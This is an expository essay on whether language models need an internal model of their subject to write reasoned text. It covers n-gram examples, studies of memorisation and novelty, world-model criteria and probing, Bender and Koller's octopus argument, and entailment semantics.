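# Whether language models can write reasoned text without modelling its subject

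## Predicting the next word, and what counts as modelling a subject

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Engineers train it on very large amounts of human writing, and it then writes one token at a time. Language models can now produce explanations of wars, orbits and mathematical proofs that read as if someone had thought about the subject. Researchers disagree on whether writing such text requires an internal model of the subject, or whether a language model can rely on thinking already done by the people who wrote its training text.

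Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that learns to predict text well learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. The computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun credit the success of language models largely to approximate retrieval from an enormous memorised store. Melanie Mitchell (2025) reports both views in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, along with a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing. The researchers split almost evenly on whether a system trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

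That disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. An example small enough to work out by hand helps to separate the two.

### Three sentences about Napoleon

Suppose the entire training text, or corpus, is this:

- Napoleon lost at Waterloo in 1815 because Prussian troops arrived
- Napoleon lost at Leipzig in 1813 because he was outnumbered
- Wellington won at Waterloo in 1815 because Prussian troops arrived

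A program counts how often each word follows another and turns the counts into probabilities. It then writes sentences by picking each next word at random according to those probabilities.

Let it look at one previous word only. The word "at" comes up three times; "Waterloo" follows it twice and "Leipzig" once, so the program writes "Waterloo" with probability 2/3. The word "in" also comes up three times, and "1815" follows it twice, "1813" once. By the time the program reaches "in", the name of the battle has dropped out of view, so the date comes out independent of it. Battle and date match with probability

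2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

and clash with probability 4/9. Nearly half the output puts Waterloo in 1813 or Leipzig in 1815. The causes wander in the same way, since "because" leads to the Prussians two times in three whatever the battle. Sixteen different sentences can come out, among them "Wellington won at Leipzig in 1813 because he was outnumbered", and only 26 times in 81 does the program reproduce one of the three it started from.

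If the program looks at the previous two words instead, "Waterloo in" leads only to "1815", "Leipzig in" only to "1813", and "1815 because" only to the Prussians. After the opening word, the only choice left is at "lost at", which either battle can follow. The program prints each of the three training sentences a third of the time and never prints anything else. All three sentences are true, and each gives a cause.

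Moving from the one-word table to the two-word table added no history. The people who wrote the three sentences knew which date went with which battle and put them close together, so a slightly wider window was enough to capture the pairing. If they had written "in the year" before each date, the two words before the date would be "the year" in all three sentences, and the chance of a match would drop back to 5/9.

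The counts also can't be used to work out what would have happened if the Prussians had stayed away. The two-word table records that "Prussian" follows "1815 because", but nothing in it represents an army or a road, so we can't remove the army and see what changes.

Textbooks call a run of n words an n-gram. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, show the same effect on the works of Shakespeare. Sentences generated from single-word counts are gibberish, while those generated from four-word sequences sound like Shakespeare, sometimes because they copy him. "It cannot be but so", for example, comes straight from *King John*. The corpus has 884,647 words and a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 7 × 10^17 possible four-word sequences, so most three-word openings have only a handful of recorded continuations. A longer window therefore increases both coherence and copying.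 It also gives every sequence missing from the corpus a probability of zero, and more data does not fix this, since even the whole web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences. The usual repairs assign a little probability to unseen sequences or fall back on shorter ones. Falling back on shorter sequences produces the error of dating Leipzig to 1815.

### From counts to a neural network

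The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This is an identity of probability theory and holds for any text. The word-count program approximates each factor using only the last word or two. A neural language model computes each factor from thousands of preceding tokens, without a table. It turns every token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention revises the list for one token using information from the others. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention lets the numbers for "it" take in information from "class".

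The network's final layer gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example in *Large Language Models*, using the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

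Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the corpus. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true token, and training tries to make the average over the text as small as possible:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

If the true word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, compared with 2.53 if it is "that". An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the loss, and repeats this across the corpus. Nobody has to label the text, because the corpus already contains the correct next word.

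In the toy example, the one-word table has an average loss of 0.64 on the date over the three sentences. The two-word table has a loss of zero because it gives the right date a probability of 1 every time. The loss is therefore lower when predictions respect a constraint, meaning a limit that the facts place on what can truly be said (here, that a battle has one date). But a stored phrase, a rule of thumb and a full chronology of the Napoleonic wars would all have zero loss if they gave the same probabilities as the two-word table, so the training objective doesn't determine which of them the network learns.

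Some sceptics argue that because engineers trained the network to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and so it cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. These sceptics mistake the objective that shaped the system for a full description of it. They also overlook that training does not stop at next-token prediction.

Next-token training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions and may answer a question with more questions. In post-training, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and then on pairs of responses that people have ranked, so that it comes to favour the preferred kind. For the most capable systems, they add a stage that teaches the model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, often using mathematics or programming problems whose answers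 a computer can check. A chatbot's explanation can therefore make sense because of the people who wrote the corpus, the people who wrote and ranked the example responses, or something the network computes.

To write, a program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Before the softmax, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Low temperatures make the text safe but repetitive, while higher ones add variety and occasional mistakes. A single silly sentence may come from an unlucky draw, so it is weak evidence about the network's probabilities.

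### Why a language model is not a lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges and printing the stored reply. If language models worked like that, their good sense would come from the stored replies.

Language models lack the room to memorise all their training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models on datasets of increasing size and estimated that GPT-type networks can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The networks memorised until they reached that capacity. As the datasets grew further, they memorised less of particular texts and began to generalise. At that rate, a network with 12 billion parameters could hold about 5.4 gigabytes. Pythia-12B,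 an open model of that size, was trained on the Pile, a public corpus of 1,254 gigabytes. That is more than 200 times what the model could hold, and text cannot be compressed that much.

The output of Pythia-12B supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) describes a search tool that checks sequences of any length against the whole Pile. Of the ten-token sequences that Pythia-12B wrote, 93% appeared nowhere in the corpus. The figure was 98% for Reddit posts and scientific texts that people wrote after the Pile's cut-off date. The network therefore copies somewhat more than people do, and many of the passages it copies are software licences and boilerplate code. Larger networks copy more than smaller ones, and the same network copies more at low temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of new ten-token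 sequences fell to 71%.

This sort of novelty is easy to produce, though. The one-word toy also writes sentences that appear nowhere in its corpus, and most of them are false. A network that isn't looking sentences up could still be doing some more refined kind of counting, and the evidence suggests that counting can match many of a network's predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built sets of rules from the n-gram statistics of the training text and compared them with the networks' predictions. The rules picked the same top next token 79% of the time on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

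In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied 1,418 snapshots of language models with up to 12 billion parameters, taken at different points in training. They tried to predict the log-probability each model gave to a word from just three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the words around it. At a peak early in training, these accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The share then fell, but never below half.

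Half is a lot for three such crude measures, but it counts less against the idea of a model of the subject than it seems to. A historian guessing the word after "Waterloo in" would also agree with the counts, because people often write "Waterloo in 1815", and they write it because it is true. We would expect a good predictor to agree with the counts whether or not it models the subject. The drop after the peak is more informative. It was steepest in the largest networks, at the stage of training where they had begun to outperform smaller ones on standard tests, and Michaelov and colleagues suspect that more complex cues influence the predictions at that stage. Even when most of the words in an explanation are predictable, whether it is correct can depend on the few that are not.

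Networks can also learn structure that counts of neighbouring words do not capture. Millière and Buckner describe language models trained on text in which the subject and verb were always adjacent. The models still got agreement right in new sentences where many words separated the two. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, use the name String Statistics Strawman for the argument that language models cannot capture the structure of language because they learn from strings and string statistics cannot capture it. They reply that learning from strings does not limit a system to representing strings. People learn to speak from sounds, and nobody concludes that people can represent only sounds.

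That reply is convincing for grammar, which shows in the strings themselves. It is less convincing for things outside the text, such as battles and planets, and some linguists deny that text alone can teach what text is about. A more cautious sceptic grants that language models generalise but holds that they only interpolate, doing well on cases sufficiently like their training examples and failing unpredictably beyond them. When the corpus includes a large share of everything people have written, interpolation covers many cases, and its limits are hard to see from outside the model.

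### Reasoned text and a model of the subject

Reasoned text gives grounds for its claims, and the grounds and conclusions fit each other and the facts. This is a property of the writing. The two-word toy produces such text in a small way.

Reasoning is a process, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. On Paul Boghossian's account, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, so a system without such attitudes cannot reason. Nicholas Shea's distinction between two kinds of step is easier to apply to a network. Some steps depend on their particular content, as when "cat" follows "curiosity killed the", while others follow a procedure that works whatever the content, such as the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". The toy's "because" depends entirely on particular content, since the toy has no continuation when the battle is unfamiliar.

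A model of the subject is an internal state that mirrors the things a text is about and their relations, and that the output depends on. Researchers usually call this a "world model", though they use the term in several senses. Most of the definitions rely on two conditions that Millière and Buckner draw from philosophical theories of representation. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

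- The information condition: some internal state must reliably carry the information in question, here that the subject is plural.
- The use condition: that information must help to produce the output, so that changing the state changes the verb in the way one would expect.

A genuine representation must also be able to be wrong. If a frog's nerve cell fires for flies and occasionally for bees, we need a reason to say that it misrepresents bees as flies, rather than correctly representing flies-or-bees. The standard answer appeals to function, meaning what evolution or training selected the state for. Next-token training selects states for predicting text, which seems different from selecting them for representing the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can provide the missing connection to the world, because the people who rank responses favour factually accurate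 ones. It is unclear how much this matters, since next-token training also rewards correct dates when most dates in the corpus are correct.

### A weak standard and a strong one

Under the weak standard, a network models a subject if the relations among its internal states match the relations among the things described, and if the network's success depends on that match. An internal ordering of battles in time would qualify if the network used it when writing dates.

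*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this standard into criteria that an experimenter can check. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes in camera images and outputs motor commands. The network contains a world model if a simple function can read the robot's place on a floor plan from some middle layer, and if that place determines how the robot moves. Accurate predictions alone don't establish that a system has a world model, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences without any model of the game.

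Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The structure must be learned, meaning that an equally simple function can't read it straight from the input. It must be emergent, meaning that the output doesn't already contain it in an obvious form. It must also be causal. They allow the structure to hold for only some inputs, and they suspect that only such local structure can be found in a general-purpose system.

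Their clearest real case is a single neuron. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they held the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron mirrors something in the world, and the network uses it. But it is only one number for one mood, which shows how little the weak standard can require.

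The strong standard adds two demands. The structure must be globally consistent, so that the network's answers about one part of the subject agree with its answers about every other part. And the network must be able to run it forward, away from the text at hand, to work out what would happen under different conditions. Mitchell passes on a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that makes the second demand concrete, using the solar system:

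- A lookup table answers only the questions stored in it.
- A map can also help to answer which planet is closest to the Sun.
- An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, can give their relative positions tomorrow.
- A simulator can answer how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

Mitchell classes the rough geography found in word statistics as a map, and language models' ability to follow who is doing what in a story as closer to an orrery. In early 2025, Mitchell knew of little evidence that language models contain simulators.

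At Waterloo, the strong standard means removing the Prussians and getting a consistent account of the afternoon, with fewer troops on one side, pressure on Wellington's line, and no later sentence in which the Prussians arrive. Many people who can explain Waterloo sensibly would struggle with this test, so failing it does not necessarily make a system equivalent to the toy. The standards also don't divide systems into two groups, because a network may use a real internal structure for part of a task and heuristics for the rest. A heuristic is a local rule that gives right answers in familiar cases without representing the whole situation. Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks combine the two.

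### Four kinds of test

Researchers have four main ways to test which standard, if any, a network meets. They can probe its internals or intervene on them, which mostly tests the weak standard. They can also study its behaviour, by asking it varied questions or seeing how it adapts to a new task, which can give some evidence about the strong standard.

The easiest test is to change the wording, numbers or conditions of a question and see whether the answers stay good. Older systems often failed in revealing ways. Mitchell recalls a network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, and had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer because the malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. Another system had mastered the video game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. The two-word toy also fails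 immediately when started with "Leipzig was fought in", because it has no entry to continue from.

A failure of this kind shows that a model relies on a heuristic only if nothing else explains the failure. Millière and Buckner borrow the distinction between performance and competence from psychology. People accept an invalid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable, but psychologists do not infer from this that people cannot reason. Success is also ambiguous, because the corpus may have contained the varied question as well as the original, or a larger set of heuristics may cover both. New material and careful controls make these explanations less likely but cannot rule them out, since any set of questions is a sample.

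A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. To test for grammatical number, the experimenter records that activity on many sentences, trains the probe on some of them to tell singular subjects from plural ones, and checks it on the rest. High accuracy supports the information condition, but the information may already have been in the input. Counts of which words occur together contain a rough geography, so a map that a probe finds inside a language model may have come ready-made from the text. One control is to pass the same input through a random function and see whether a probe does as well on the result. A probe can also detect something that correlates with the fact instead of the fact itself. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that others had built to detect whether a language model's internal activity marks a statement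 as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the training statements. Even a perfectly accurate probe may be reading information that the network never uses.

To address that last gap, experimenters change a network's internal activity and check whether its output changes as predicted. When researchers erased the information about grammatical number, the network's verbs stopped agreeing with their subjects. Errors allow a more precise test. Suppose a network writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe detects "plural" in its internal activity. If pushing that activity towards "singular" corrects the verb, the network probably chose the wrong verb because it had represented the subject as plural.

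This is the best evidence available for the use condition, but it covers only the outputs and inputs that the experimenter tried. The mood neuron steers the tone of a review but does not determine which character comes next, and a structure that matters in one domain may go unused in another. An intervention with no effect is hard to interpret, because a network can hold the same information in several layers, and changing one copy leaves the others intact. Even a clear success shows only that the network uses a representation of the current state, not that it can simulate how that state would change.

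In an adaptation test, the experimenter trains the network a little further on a new task that depends on the same subject and examines which rule it learns. A few examples always fit several rules, and the kind of rule a learner tends to learn is its inductive bias. Suppose historians found an error in the calendar and someone added "Waterloo was fought in 1816" to the toy's corpus. A reader with a model of the subject would move the Prussians' arrival to 1816 as well. The two-word table gains an entry for "fought in" but still prints 1815 in both old sentences about Waterloo. One advantage of this test is that the experimenter doesn't have to guess in advance where in the network a model of the subject would be or what form it would take.

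However, the outcome depends on the training as well as the network. Futrell and Mahowald describe how researchers trained one kind of network to turn statements into questions, and it learned a rule based on word order. Later researchers used the same dataset with a more realistic training objective, and their language models learned a rule based on sentence structure. A network that adapts badly may therefore lack a model of the subject, or it may have one that the extra training failed to draw on.

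## The octopus argument: whether text alone can teach what text is about

The tests described so far all examine a network after training. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue from the nature of the training data that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is given. The dispute, best known for a thought experiment about an octopus, began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, which Julian Michael traces in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020).

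### Two islands and a cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. Using telegraphs left by earlier visitors, they type messages to each other over an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is extremely intelligent and very good at detecting statistical patterns, but it knows no English at first and can't see either island. Over time it learns to predict how B will answer A. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and can often replace one another. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

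This works at first, because A and B mostly exchanged trivial notes about their days. Bender and Koller allow that the octopus could keep up such an exchange, since the messages only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and cannot build anything from the instructions. It has seen similar-looking messages about mangos and nails, so it sends B's usual reply to those, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because A assumes that an English speaker meant something by it.

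Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus cannot give a useful answer, and A would discover the deception if the bear did not kill A first.

Bender and Koller also gave the bear prompt to a real system, OpenAI's GPT-2. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. When they gave it "Three plus five equals", it continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. Larger networks with the same training objective later learned to do such sums, so Bender and Koller were wrong about pure language models in general.

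### What the argument assumes

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across, and understanding as working out the intent behind an expression. In one of their examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The listener has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside the coat, and no dictionary entry for Napoleon includes that meaning.

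The argument then needs four premises:

- Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
- Training text contains only form.
- Form alone does not carry enough information to recover the link.
- A system without the link will sooner or later write things that a speaker who has it would not.

These lead to two conclusions. The first is that a language model does not learn meaning, and the second is that its text will eventually stop making sense. A reader can accept one without the other, and only the second bears on whether reasoned text needs a model of its subject.

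One objection is that the octopus heard only two people chatting, while a language model's corpus includes survival manuals and reports of bear attacks. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, since the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. People always have new things to say, so an octopus that didn't know what the words meant would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This reply assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding. Language models write mostly new sequences and lack the room to store their corpora, so they must be doing something other than memorising, and the reply doesn't establish how far that can go.

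### Does text contain only form?

Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is about the programming language Java. Suppose we train a language model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does when it runs, and then ask it for a program's output. They call this test ridiculous to make the point that the training data lacks what the model would need to pass it.

Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary, because a network that predicts the next token lowers its loss by correctly predicting the number in the test, whether or not anyone has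 told it what a test is. Programmers put that number there because the code returns it, so the text already contains information about part of what the code does. The same is true of arithmetic, since people who write "three plus five equals" usually go on to write "eight".

The argument also applies only to language models as Bender and Koller define them, which are systems trained solely to predict strings. They explicitly exclude systems trained on data that mark how texts relate in meaning, and they accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with pictures. A chatbot post-trained on human ratings is at best a borderline case of a language model in their sense.

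They also reject the comparison with children, who supposedly learn a language just by hearing it. English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person who played with them but not from Mandarin television. Toddlers learned a new word when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what a very different learner can get from trillions of words.

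### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave this view its slogan when they described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. In the same passage they went further than the octopus argument, denying that generated text is grounded in communicative intent, in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind.

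Bender and Mitchell both published updates in 2026, and the title of Mitchell's rejects the statement that AI is a stochastic parrot. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, draws on Mitchell's update in a line-by-line reading of the passage. On this reading, the claim is about what the generated text is based on, not everything a company builds around the network. A chatbot that can look up a timetable can report whether a train has left, but Salvaggio thinks this changes little about meaning, because the departure reaches the network as more text. This seems to dismiss the lookup too quickly. If the train is late, the timetable and the answer both change, which is much of what we want from a sentence about a train.

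Bender's position has hardly changed. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) repeats that a language model's only input is form and that the octopus learns only patterns in form. Bender adds that even a competent reader gets only part of the meaning from the words. Suppose someone deciding whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining, and a friend says yes. The friend can still deny having recommended the umbrella. The words give a conventional meaning, but the listener needs common sense and context to work out what the friend is committed to, and must reason further to conclude anything about umbrellas.

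All of this supports the claim about communicative intent better than the claim about a model of the world. The octopus can't tell which object is the coconut, but it might still have worked out from the messages that a catapult throws coconuts, that rope can break, and that a heavier load needs thicker rope. If its replies depended on an internal state that mirrored those relations, that state would meet the weak standard for a model of the subject, even if nothing connected it to real coconuts.

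The octopus argument avoids the redescription fallacy because it starts from what the data contain, not from what engineers trained the network to do, and Millière and Buckner accept that training data can limit what a network learns. The phrase "only patterns in form" comes closer to committing the fallacy. Everything the octopus learns comes from patterns in messages, so the phrase would be true whatever the octopus learned, and it does not settle whether those patterns include the workings of a catapult.

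Bender and Koller's treatment of translation raises a similar difficulty. They mention systems that learn to translate from separate bodies of text in two languages, with no sentence paired with its translation. They admit that if such systems became as good as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest concluding instead that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone may define understanding this way, but then good performance can never count as evidence of it, and only the prediction that the text will eventually contain mistakes can be tested.

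### Words that refer without a speaker who knows

Some critics of the octopus argument accept that words get their meaning from the world but deny that each speaker has to rebuild that connection. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that a name refers through a chain of use. Someone first gives a thing its name, others pick the name up, and it continues to refer to that thing even when used by someone who knows almost nothing about it or has false beliefs about it. A pupil who thinks Leipzig is a French general is wrong because the name still refers to the city.

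Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. People used the words in the corpus to refer to things, so if a language model counts as part of the community that uses those words, its output can refer to the same things. In Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's version, which they call "bibliotechnism", language models are a cultural technology whose output has meaning because it derives causally from text that people meant.

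Millière and Buckner set out the main difficulties. Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person it came from, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Steffen Koch replies that the model's design serves the same purpose, because engineers built it to continue past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. Names that the model makes up are harder to explain. It can draw a picture out of typed characters and give one of the parts a name nobody has used before, so there is no chain of earlier uses to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond that if attributing intentions to the system best explains its behaviour, then it has them.

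Inherited reference may well answer the charge that a language model's output is meaningless, but on the simplest versions even the word-count toy's output has meaning. When the toy prints "Wellington won at Leipzig in 1813", the sentence is about Wellington and Leipzig, even though it is false. So a system can write sentences about a subject without modelling it, and inherited reference does not help to explain why a language model's sentences are so often true or why its reasons fit its conclusions.

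Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the premise that words must connect to something outside language to have meaning. They argue that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without an object to point to, and text provides rich evidence about how such concepts are related. This account fits abstract subjects better than physical things such as bears. It also inherits old problems. If every connection contributes to meaning, changing one belief could change the meaning of every word. Millière and Buckner add that it is unclear whether statistical links between words amount to the inferential links the theory needs or only resemble them.

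### A language that needs no world inside

The psychologist Elan Barenholtz agrees with Bender and Koller that a language model has no access to the world, but draws the opposite conclusion about how good its text can be. Barenholtz's *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (May 2026) describes imaginary archaeologists who find clay tablets in an unknown script, and an algorithm that predicts the right half of every tablet from the left half. We would still want to know what the symbols mean, but we would have learned that the writing contains enough structure to predict how it continues. Barenholtz argues that language models show our own language is like this, because a model can talk even though it represents "red" only by its distance from "orange", "blood", "firetruck" and every other word.

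In December 2026 Barenholtz, in *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*, extended the argument to the brain. The essay discusses two findings that many researchers count as evidence for world models: simple decoders can read the coordinates of cities from a language model's internal activity, and a network trained only on moves in the game Othello encodes the board. Barenholtz doubts the need for such models, because a brain exists to produce useful behaviour. If its input contains enough information to reconstruct the world, it could use that information to act directly, without building a model first.

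One answer is that an internal stand-in for the subject is efficient when many outputs depend on the same facts. A network that has to write about Waterloo in thousands of contexts could learn a separate rule for each, or it could store one record of who fought there and when, and use it every time. The single record may use less of the network's limited capacity. Researchers need probes and interventions to find out whether a particular network works this way, because a general argument about what brains are for can't settle it.

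Even if a language model represents words only through their relations to one another, those relations could still represent the world. A dot on a map of Belgium also has no content apart from its position relative to the other dots, but the map is useful because those positions match the positions of towns. A language model that used its internal relations in the same way would meet the weak standard, even if we preferred not to call them a world model.

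Barenholtz's main argument, from sufficiency, is that a language model can generate language from the structure of language alone, so that structure must have been there already. This leaves open where the structure came from. *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026) accepts that the structure exists but locates it in texts rather than in language itself. It follows the linguist Roy Harris, for whom language is something people do in a particular situation and a text is only a trace of it. On that view, Barenholtz would have a theory of an archive, the record that past communication left behind. Phillip Hart, a reader who commented on the May essay, makes the plainer point that these structures "didn't create themselves". If the text on the tablets can be predicted from the tablets alone, that is because their scribes wrote in an orderly way about an orderly world.

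### The murderer's name

Ilya Sutskever's best-known example challenges the premise that text holds too little information. A language model is given a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues, up to the point on the last page where the detective says "the murderer is". The model then has to predict the next word, which is a name. Sutskever argues that it must have followed the plot to predict that name well.

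Suppose the book has eight possible culprits. A guesser who knows only their names gives each a probability of 1/8, so the loss on the murderer's name is ln 8, or 2.08. Any reader of the genre also picks up rules of thumb, such as that the culprit is not the man the police arrested in chapter three and is seldom a stranger who has just arrived. If such rules leave three equally likely names, the loss drops to 1.10. A reader who has put the clues together and is 90% sure of the right name has a loss of 0.11. On these made-up figures, rules of thumb account for about half of the reduction in loss, and following the plot accounts for the rest.

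The scene makes the culprit's name even easier to predict. A fictional detective usually goes through the alibis and explains who had the key to the greenhouse before naming anyone, so a reader who started at that page could often supply the name. For a famous novel, the corpus may also contain reviews and plot summaries that reveal it.

Training also gives little reward for finding the solution. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, that last reduction of about one unit of loss on a single token lowers the average by 0.00001. Keeping track of the story lowers the average far more, because it improves predictions throughout the novel. For example, a dead colonel does not answer the door, and a maid who left for London in chapter two cannot overhear a quarrel in chapter four. So we should expect next-token training to teach a model to keep track of people and places long before it teaches the model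 to solve murders.

The argument is therefore sound as a claim about near-perfect prediction. A system that reliably named the culprit in new novels that break the genre's conventions could hardly do so without following the plot. But the argument does not show that any actual language model predicts this well. A fairer test would use an unpublished novel, stop before the detective explains anything, and then change one clue so that a different person is guilty. A model that follows the plot should change its guess accordingly.

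Even if a model solved the murder, part of the octopus argument would still hold. The book contains everything needed to solve it, and a reader could solve a murder set on an invented planet. The model's success would show that text can teach how the parts of a situation fit together, but it wouldn't show that text can teach anyone to recognise a greenhouse.

### What writers leave out

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen turned this idea into a theorem in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022). A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Merrill and colleagues proved that if writers follow certain principles, one can work out from the probabilities of texts which sentences entail which.

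Their simplest case assumes writers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

We can check this on a small corpus. Imagine 1,200 people, of whom 400 have no cat, 400 have one and 400 have two. Each writes two sentences, chosen from "I have no cat", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". People with no cat write "I have no cat" twice, and people with one cat write "I have a cat" twice. For people with two cats, both "I have a cat" and "I have two cats" are true, so each of the four possible pairs comes up about 100 times.

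An octopus could work out which sentence entails the other by counting pairs of sentences sent over the cable. In this corpus, "two cats" is followed by "a cat" 100 times and by itself 100 times. These counts match, so "two cats" entails "a cat". The reverse doesn't hold, because "a cat" is followed by "two cats" 100 times but by itself 500 times, since people with one cat also write "a cat" twice.

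Real writers do not pick true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to, and Merrill and colleagues modelled a writer who weighs the information in a sentence against the effort of writing it. For such writers, with $ marking the end of a text, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares writing y after x with stopping after x. The right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. If x entails y, then y gives the reader nothing new in either case, so only the effort of writing it remains, which is the same on both sides. A later erratum noted that rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.

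This contradicts the premise that form carries too little information, at least for relations between sentences. It doesn't address how words connect to the world, since every count would stay the same if the 1,200 people kept dogs and called them "cats". But entailment is a large part of what makes text reasoned, and the evidence of it here comes from people who knew how many animals they had.

The theorem is about an ideal language model, whose probabilities are all exactly right. Merrill and colleagues estimated that recovering entailment between four-word sentences from bare counts would take about 10^10 sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's corpus. Ten-word sentences would take about 10^17, or ten million such corpora. They also tried the test on an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible states of the world. Simple tables of three-item sequences separated entailed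 pairs from the rest better than chance, and better than raw counts of whole texts did. A system can therefore pick up some of the logic that writers put into a corpus without modelling what the text is about.

Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to real language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled. The models' probabilities separated entailed pairs from the others well above chance, and on the broad collections, models that predicted text better also separated the pairs better. But the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, since writers who avoid redundancy should seldom state what they have already implied. The predicted direction held only for some constructions,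 such as sentences joined by "and" or "or".

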